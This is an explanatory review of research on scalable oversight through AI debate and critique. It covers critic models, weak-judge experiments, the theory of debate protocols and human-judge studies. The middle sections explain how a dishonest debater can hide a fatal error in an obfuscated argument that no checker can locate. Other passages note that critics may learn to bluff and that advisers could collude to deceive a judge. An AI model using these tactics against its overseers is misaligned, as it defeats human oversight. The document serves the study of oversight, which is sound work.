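Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between the AI and the judge in experiments should come from several abilities, because future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* repeated this argument in October 2026. On this view, experiments that hide a story from the judge make oversight look too easy, because the judge can understand every sentence of the story and one sentence often settles the question.

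*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes advantages of both designs. Hiding information from the judge leaves its reasoning intact. It also imitates a situation in which a model has reasons for its behaviour that even an equally skilled judge couldn't see. Using a weaker model as the judge captures other parts of the gap between judge and model, but the judge may be so limited that its verdicts are mostly noise. The gap between a small model and a large one may also differ from the gap between a person and a superhuman system.

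People who can't find an answer themselves can often still follow a good explanation of it. Hiding a story from a judge leaves this ability intact, whereas a small model may lack it even for simple logic. So the hidden-story results are probably too optimistic about work that people can't follow, and the results with small judges may be too pessimistic about work that people can follow. Kenton and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge the arguments of superhuman AI.

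The answer probably also depends on the task. A person who could never have found a fault in a large program may recognise it at once when a critic supplies an input that makes the program crash. This resembles the tenant's missing clause, although the judge had the whole program from the start. If no such test exists and the critic can only offer a difficult argument, the person is more like Kenton and colleagues' weaker judges.

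## What the critic knows and what the judge checks

A critic protects the judge from a wrong answer only if it finds and states the flaw and the judge acts on the objection. More capable models may be better critics, but they also write answers whose flaws are harder to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) measured both effects.

### Harder flaws and better critics

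Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained five models of increasing capability to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. The models learned by imitating critiques people had written. In one example, a summary placed a story about a king called Steve in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story was set in the video game Minecraft.

People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more of them when they could see a model's critiques. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people who saw the critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often.

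Each model criticised its own summaries, so the researchers could compare how well it wrote summaries with how well it criticised them. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, yet they were generally better at criticising their own work. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes the researchers as saying that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing.

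Whether scale helps the judge depends on this balance. Suppose an unaided judge overlooks the flaw in a share *m* of wrong answers, the critic states the flaw in a share *c* of those cases, and the judge acts on a share *v* of those objections. Then

share of wrong answers accepted = *m*(1 − *cv*)

A larger model raises both *m* and *c*. The figures below are invented.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
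|---|---|---|
| Flaws an unaided judge overlooks (*m*) | 40% | 60% |
| Overlooked flaws the critic states (*c*) | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted if the judge acts on every correct objection | 28% | 24% |
| Wrong answers accepted if the judge acts on half of them | 34% | 42% |

The larger model helps a judge who acts on every correct objection and misleads one who ignores half of them. The formula leaves out false objections, which can make a judge reject correct answers.

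A critic may also detect a flaw but fail to state it. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling whether an answer was flawed than at writing a critique that showed why. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models, and OpenAI called reducing it an important priority. If a model can tell that its answer is wrong but can't explain the error, the judge has nothing to check.

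### Critics of program code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critics on programs that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe them, then used human ratings of critiques to train a critic called CriticGPT. One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only the start of each file's path. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name began with "safedir" would also pass the check.

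CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Larger critics missed fewer bugs, but training also made a large difference. The researchers roughly estimated that ChatGPT would have needed 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT.

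The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques reported more false bugs as well as more real ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so much of their contribution was checking.

The people who rated the critiques had a description of the known bug. McAleese and colleagues therefore measured how good the critiques were, but not whether a judge without that description would reach the right verdict.

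### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether critiques improve a weaker judge's verdicts. They describe the experiment in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post accompanying the May 2026 paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The proposer solved a problem, and the critic, a second copy of the same strong model, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. Both then wrote two more rounds of arguments. The judge saw the problem and the whole exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

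The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives examples of a transformation that the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. Every proposer was better at the task than its judge. The gap was widest on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and to recognising wrong ones. With TP and FP for correct and wrong answers accepted, and FN and TN for correct and wrong answers rejected,

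F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60.8% of the answers are correct and the judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 scores are 0.756 for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

In the table below, the critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus that of a judge that sees only the solution, in points. The leads are approximate values calculated from the published counts of right and wrong verdicts. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking.

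| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy → debate | Critic's lead | Verdicts checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.69 → 0.83 | +19 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.77 → 0.91 | +18 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 → 0.77 | +12 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.78 → 0.79 | −6 | 82% → 31% |
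| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 → 0.74 | +1 | 67% → 53% |

Debate improved on consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from catching wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all verdicts. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from about 61% to 33% for Qwen, from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Claude. The judges did not reject many more correct answers.

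The puzzle results also show that an explanation can both inform and mislead the same judge. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it rejected correct answers in 21% of all verdicts and accepted incorrect ones in 16%. Hearing the proposer's defence reduced wrongful rejections to 2.5% but raised wrongful acceptances to 27.7%. Adding a critic, to make it a debate, cut wrongful rejections further to 0.8% and reversed most of the rise in wrongful acceptances, bringing them down to 18.5%.

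### Checking a claim or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge alone at classifying answers as correct or wrong, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairings, including those where debate didn't help.

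One programming task asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The program used *n* as the lower bound for this total, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge checked the sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved the program. When the critic pointed to the lower bound, the judge worked it out for itself and tested three nodes with a total of three. The program accepted this input, although it should have rejected it because the smallest possible total for three nodes is five.

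The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, rejected a correct objection. The critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The correct output was 1, and the program printed 4. The critic mistakenly said it printed 0, but was right that the program failed. The judge wrote a table claiming that the program had a special case for zero and printed 1. The program had no such case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

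The figures for checking come from Claude Opus, which reviewed the transcripts with a questionnaire. No person has tested its ratings for consistency, so the large drop for gpt-oss is more informative than the exact percentages.

It is less clear that the successful judges benefited from checking. Whenever they saw a critique, their macro-F1 came within about three points of the critic's, which would also happen if they copied its verdict. A judge who kept the critic's good objections and discarded its bad ones could have done better than the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was also much lower when the critic was wrong (0.47) than when the critic was right (0.88). Part of that difference may arise because the critic errs on harder questions. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless write in their post that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping", which is hard to reconcile with the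 paper's account of judges who verify.

A judge also becomes more accurate by copying a better critic. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critics were barely better than the judges, so debate might have failed even if the judges had checked everything. Both conditions were missing in the same pairings, and five pairings are too few to separate their effects from each other or from that of general capability. Pairing a judge that rarely checks with a much better critic would show whether checking is necessary. Checking probably matters more when training rewards the critic for winning, because such a critic may learn to bluff, as the critic in Google DeepMind's experiment did.

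Checking can also introduce mistakes. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly approved a program, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected it for a bug that an earlier line already prevented. The researchers had instructed the judge to verify the program independently and distrust the proposer's defence. When they removed such instructions, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate. About half of debate's original advantage over consultancy had come from instructions that hurt the judge mainly when it had no critic.

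A stronger judge further reduced debate's advantage over consultancy. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, consultancy reached 0.81 under the original instructions while debate stayed at 0.84. With the simpler instructions, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The critic was now the same model as the judge and had little to add.

### One critique without rebuttals

The later rounds added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions whether they saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first response. Arnesen and colleagues also found that replies contributed little when the judge could not see the story. Elasky and colleagues count everything after the critic's first response as rebuttal, so the shorter version still contains one direct challenge to the solution.

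Leaving out the rebuttals cut the cost of a debate between the Claude models from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle, but that experiment involved no training. Training with Google DeepMind's weakened judge produced a better proposer when rebuttals were allowed, so rebuttals may still be useful during training even though they rarely change a verdict on fixed answers.

Giving judges more text from proposers did not replace a critic. On the programming tasks, the researchers had two consultants each solve the problem and defend their own solution. The larger Qwen judge did not become significantly more accurate, and the smaller one became less accurate. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, much of debate's advantage came from adding a second consultant, but that consultant argued for the opposite answer. In the programming study, the second consultant might agree with the first.

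Results on competition mathematics, which the researchers added to the post in June 2026, show that the choice of baseline matters. With the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.75 and consultancy 0.68, but a judge who saw the solution alone also scored 0.75. Debate avoided the harm done by the proposer's defence but did not improve on the solution alone. With the larger Qwen models, debate scored 0.69, compared with 0.54 for consultancy and 0.64 for the solution alone, so the critic did help the judge in that case.

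### What readers objected to

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the set-up was not really debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer. The commenter thought it was more like a complicated grader, and that scalable oversight needs tests in which the models are adversaries. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were collaborative. They described a possible reward scheme for training, in which one model gains and the other loses when they disagree, both lose if they agree on a wrong answer, and neither gains anything if they agree on a correct one. They have not yet published training results, so it is unknown whether the critic would still be as reliable after training with these rewards.

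The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favoured debate because it penalises judges who accept too often. Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges guess at random. Both are right half the time, but a judge who accepts half of the answers has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% has a macro-F1 of about 0.40.

In their reply, Elasky and colleagues defended the measure using the Claude pairing as an example. They wrote that the judge in consultancy always agreed with the proposer, which gave it an accuracy of 60.8% and a macro-F1 of 0.378. The example shows how accuracy can make an undiscerning judge look better than it is, but it doesn't match their published results. By the paper's counts, that judge accepted about 86% of the answers, with an accuracy of about 70% and a macro-F1 of 0.615.

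Their other answers are more convincing. They calculated that random judges with the acceptance rates observed for the larger Qwen pair would give debate a lead of only one point, compared with the 14 they measured. They also used Youden's J, which is TPR − FPR and equals zero for any random judge. Debate's advantage on this measure was significant in every pairing where they reported a gain. Ordinary accuracy rose too, by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair and by about 11 for Gemini and Claude. The choice of measure therefore affects only the size of the gain.

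Another reader noted that the critic and judge always came from the same family of models. They might understand each other unusually well, or they might share blind spots that a critic from another developer would expose. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were the more likely problem and planned to test pairs from different families.

Errors in the answer key can also distort the comparison. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the false positive rate to 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows. The judge approved correct programs that were labeled wrong in the key. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

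### Letting the advisers reach agreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, make the exchange more collaborative. They gave two strong models expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 cases in which exactly one model was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and after each exchange each model could keep its own answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model then gave the verdict.

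| Help the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent explanations | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and questions. But always choosing the better model's answer in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because a user may not know which model is better. When Jiang and colleagues balanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in nearly every combination.

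Whether disagreement resolution worked better than debate depended on the judge's ability. Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different ability, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models, as advisers. Disagreement resolution was on average 6.3 percentage points more accurate than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate for the two stronger groups. Stronger judges could learn from the conflict in a debate, but disagreement resolution left them little to decide.

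The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Judge accuracy was therefore close to the share of cases in which the advisers agreed on the correct answer. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed on the wrong answer. Judges were right about 38% of the time after disagreement resolution, compared with 57% when they read the two explanations separately.

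Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are honest. If both models share a false belief or cooperate to deceive the judge, neither will raise the objection that might have led the judge to check.

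## Arguments too long for the judge to check

In the debate experiments so far, the judge could read every argument in full. A more capable model may support its answer with a proof, a program or a body of evidence that nobody has time to read. The researchers who proposed debate had this situation in mind, and in their theory more capable debaters make the judge more reliable.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

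*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater can pick out a false part of a lying opponent's argument, make the opponent defend it in more detail, pick out a false part of that defence, and continue until the dispute is about something the judge can check.

They illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test them all. Alice must also say how many primes are below 512. If she gives the true figure, 97, her total implies 76 in the upper half, but there are only 75. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide it again. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A hundred halvings would cover a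 range of about 10³⁰ numbers, and the judge would still test only one.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If both debaters play optimally, a debate of moderate length lets a judge with moderate computing power reach the right answer. This holds for any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. "Moderate" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and the questions a computer can settle with that much memory form the class PSPACE. A judge who checks one model's solution without an opponent can settle only the questions in NP, which most complexity theorists believe is a much smaller class.

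More capable debaters come closer to optimal play, while the judge's final check stays the same size. But optimal play requires Bob to always know which half contains the lie, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The judge must also get the final step right, and people make systematic errors. Irving and colleagues call the theorem only an analogy. They also warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies the opponent cannot refute, which is one reason to have a model debate a copy of itself.

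Their only formal experiment used handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when two opposing search programs chose the pixels, one of them arguing for a false digit. That program had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%. Alice's count of the primes is a similar commitment, because she can't revise it once Bob attacks.

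Khan and colleagues later found that language models had an advantage in debates when they argued for the truth, but these debaters could search a whole 5,000-word story for evidence. The 2018 argument also covers disputes far too large for either debater to search.

### An error that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In these obfuscated arguments, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

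They give a simplified example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. A quick test proves it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A liar who claims it is prime can say that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but would have to factor the number to find out which.

A liar can also create this situation without a hard mathematical problem. To defend a false statement F, she chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. She can split each assertion in a similar way, which gives four assertions with exactly one error. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, one of them false, and she doesn't know which one either. In the physics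 debates, the dishonest debaters did something similar with claims that an honest debater could plausibly have made.

Now suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge checks five at random. The chance of finding the error is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. Five successful checks are also almost no evidence that the argument is sound. If the judge began by thinking that a sound argument and a flawed one were equally likely, the probability that it is sound becomes

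0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.995) = 50.1%

The judge can't solve this problem by rejecting every argument too long to check, because many correct conclusions also depend on long arguments. A dishonest opponent can always claim that a sound argument contains an error he can't locate, and the judge will find this nearly impossible to distinguish from an honest opponent making the same claim about a flawed argument.

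A stronger liar gains from this because she has to write out only the branch under discussion. Going from ten rounds of splitting to twenty about doubles her work, but it raises the number of places the error could be from about a thousand to about a million. An honest opponent who also did twice as much work could search only twice as many steps, so equal gains in capability favour the liar in arguments of this kind. An honest debater who understands the subject better might recognise where the error must be, but Barnes and Christiano worry about arguments whose structure has little to do with how the model knows the answer.

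They concluded that debate can be trusted only for conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own computing resources, and they had no solution to this limitation. Their evidence came from a limited set of physics questions, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. For an argument with 1,000 steps, the judge needs one check instead of 500. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, and the honest strategy wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

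Bob must be able to predict how a person would judge each step, and the argument must be short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that people can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

People will also disagree about individual steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a clear flaw in its methods and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree with her. If Bob disputes this, the raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her prediction.

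Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore depends on a number *K*, which limits how much these errors can affect the conclusion. If each judgment's probability shifts by at most δ, the conclusion's probability must shift by less than *K*δ. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*². When *K* is small, the number of judgments does not depend on the argument's length. In the worst case, *K* is about as large as the number of steps, and the protocol needs more human judgments than there are steps to read.

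### Doubting a claim without locating the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also covers arguments that nobody writes out in full. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks the sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error, and if she is wrong, she loses that amount. In the last round, the protocol measures the error against human judgment. In earlier rounds, it compares Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply.

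Bob now only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be false, not find the flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part into ten in the same way, his error falls to about 1 point. A third split brings the full argument to 1,000 steps and his error to about 0.1 points. Alice earns very little because she can't pick out the false part.

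However, a dishonest Bob could express the same small doubts about a sound argument, and Alice could correct him by only 0.1 points on each step. The protocol can therefore accept an argument only if small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Under this condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε.

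An argument with 1,000 steps that must all hold is very unstable. If one randomly chosen step contains an error, each step has only a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000. The claim that most studies support a drug is much more stable if two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

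An honest Alice earns a positive reward against any Bob if she can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable. The protocol may reject a correct argument because it is unstable. A dishonest Alice loses on average to a suitably trained Bob who uses somewhat more computation than she does, even if she hides an error in an unstable argument. Alice's average reward would also indicate whether training had worked.

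These guarantees have limits. Soundness holds on average over many questions, so Bob may still fail on some of them. His winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so he has to adapt whenever she changes hers. The guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for a debate with *d* levels of splitting. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096 of the largest possible reward in the final round, a difference that noise during training could easily hide.

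An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

### Rejecting arguments that depend on a single step

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random for the next round, and a person judges the sub-claim left after the final round.

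To choose the odds, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. Any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is ρ, the same number as in the stability condition. He then picks each sub-claim with probability

weight of the sub-claim / ρ

If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

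Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that the majority decides. If the majority does not support it, at least 17 of her 66 papers must be wrong. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ about 3.9, and picking one of them at random has at least a 26% chance of exposing her. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, one error is enough to overturn the majority, so ρ is 50 and she loses if the limit is lower.

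With *d* levels, one run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this minimum is 1/64, and 200 runs would catch the false answer at least about 96% of the time. If each claim has 99 parts, the full argument contains almost a million claims at its lowest level.

The guarantee holds for every individual question, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does. Bob needs to understand the argument's structure, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false. A stronger Alice therefore gains nothing by hiding an error more cleverly, as long as the person at the end judges correctly.

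The drawback is that Alice loses with a 1,000-step chain even when every step is correct. Splitting the chain into smaller pieces doesn't help. A claim that needs both its parts to hold has a ρ of 2, and ten levels of such claims give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only collect human judgments and cannot analyse how people make them. Even an honest Bob working with the judge would need a number of judgments roughly proportional to ρ^*d*.

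The three later protocols treat a 1,000-step argument differently from the original one:

| Protocol | One hidden flaw | No flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate, when Bob can't locate flaws | Usually accepted | Accepted |
| Doubly-efficient debate, if Alice can write out every step | Rejected | Accepted |
| Prover-estimator debate | Rejected on average | May be rejected |
| Sensitivity limit below 1,000 | Rejected | Rejected |

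Some arguments are naturally robust to a single error. For example, many separate tests can make a strong case that a program works, even if one test is unreliable. A contract, by contrast, is often fragile, since one misplaced comma can cost a company millions.

A sufficiently robust argument may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They design protocols in which a single model convinces a much weaker checker. If the conclusion would survive errors in up to 1% of the human judgments behind it, the checker needs on the order of a hundred spot checks, however many judgments there are. They suggest making arguments more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. But their method requires the model to lay out the computation's structure in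 advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice split her claims as the debate proceeds.

### Training language models to play the game

All these theorems describe what the best strategies would achieve, but training may not find those strategies. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026, AAAI symposium) tested this for prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou started with two copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and had them debate answers to QuALITY questions. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge.

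The researchers trained the estimator to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it assigned to a sub-claim and the sub-claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). They updated the prover less often, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a published debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it could read the story.

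Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not reliably produce the intended behaviour under this kind of training. They describe the failures as structural rather than a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish that, because their largest model was small by current standards and they trained it for only 120 iterations. The theorems also require stable arguments, and a prover that can't produce relevant sub-claims doesn't supply them. They write in the abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies. The data from the training runs fit the second description better, because the prover barely changed from its starting point.

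The estimator's failure is still informative because its task was easier than it would normally be under the protocol. Guan and Hou trained it on the judge models' verdicts about individual sub-claims, whereas in the protocol the judge gives a verdict only at the end. Models that can't learn to estimate probabilities with this extra help are unlikely to learn from the protocol's much weaker signal.

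The experiment's debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so it did not test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory. Google DeepMind's experiment of August 2026 trained much more capable models successfully, but with a simpler form of debate in which the judge could read the whole solution. Guan and Hou propose getting the training to work on simple claims with reliable answers before trying deep arguments with hidden errors.

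## Human judges, their prior beliefs and their votes

Guan and Hou used AI models as judges, as did the other experiments that trained models to win debates, so it matters whether these results carry over to people. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with hidden stories, people judged more accurately than AI models under every arrangement. But in a quarter of the debates that people judged wrongly, they had misread the debate or missed key evidence. Those judges were unlikely to know the stories, so they had no opinion to defend, whereas on many real questions people already believe something before anyone starts arguing.

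### Judges who start with a false belief

In October 2026, María Victoria Carro and colleagues reported a test of human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, and about half held the false belief.

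One topic was supersonic aircraft, and the false general belief was that nobody has built a reliable one. A specific question was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and later concluded that such flights were not viable. In the debate, one side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The other argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

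No experts checked the statements, so some labels could be wrong. In this pair, the "false" statement is partly true, because the American government paid to develop a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971.

Either two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, or a single copy argued for an assigned statement as a consultant. Each participant judged only one exchange, giving an answer and a confidence rating before and after it. The study analysed 507 human decisions across five arrangements, so each result comes from a much smaller group. The table also includes Claude Sonnet 4, one of the AI judges, and shows how many verdicts changed, calculated from the published percentages.

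| Judge and arrangement | Verdicts | Accuracy before → after | Right verdicts abandoned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| People, debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 192 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 22 of 162 | 7 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 190 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |

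The improvement for people who saw a debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy made people no more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%.

### What the starting points explain

The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its rise could be a recovery from an unlucky start. If all 92 people in the debate group had guessed again, about half would have been right. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than that, because its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

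The verdicts that changed are better evidence. After a debate, people abandoned 11% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. After a consultancy, they abandoned 44% and corrected 41%, so they changed their minds about as often when they were right as when they were wrong. If the debate group had started at the consultancy group's 51.3% accuracy and changed its answers at the same rates, it would have finished at about 63%, so a chance difference in starting accuracy doesn't explain why debate did better.

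The starting point does explain much of the contrast between people and Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier section gave the condition for debate to help a judge who starts with accuracy *a*, corrects a share *f* of wrong verdicts and spoils a share *s* of right ones. Rearranged, the condition is

*a* < *f* / (*f* + *s*)

With the human rates, the limit is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.11), or about 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 started above this limit, at 85%, and people who started there would also have fallen, to about 81% at the human rates. Claude abandoned right answers at the same rate as people did but corrected a smaller share of its mistakes. However, it made only 28 mistakes, and those were probably on the harder questions. The human rates are also uncertain, since only four people abandoned a right answer after a debate.

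Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate added little to what the models knew, but it gave people information they lacked.

A judge that starts high can still improve. GPT-5.2 started level with Claude but rose to 90%, while Claude's fall was not quite statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, although it had more room to improve than the others. These results vary too much to support a single conclusion about AI judges.

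### Whether debate corrects the belief itself

People who held the false general belief gained most from debate. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, still below half, while the accuracy of people who held the true belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other.

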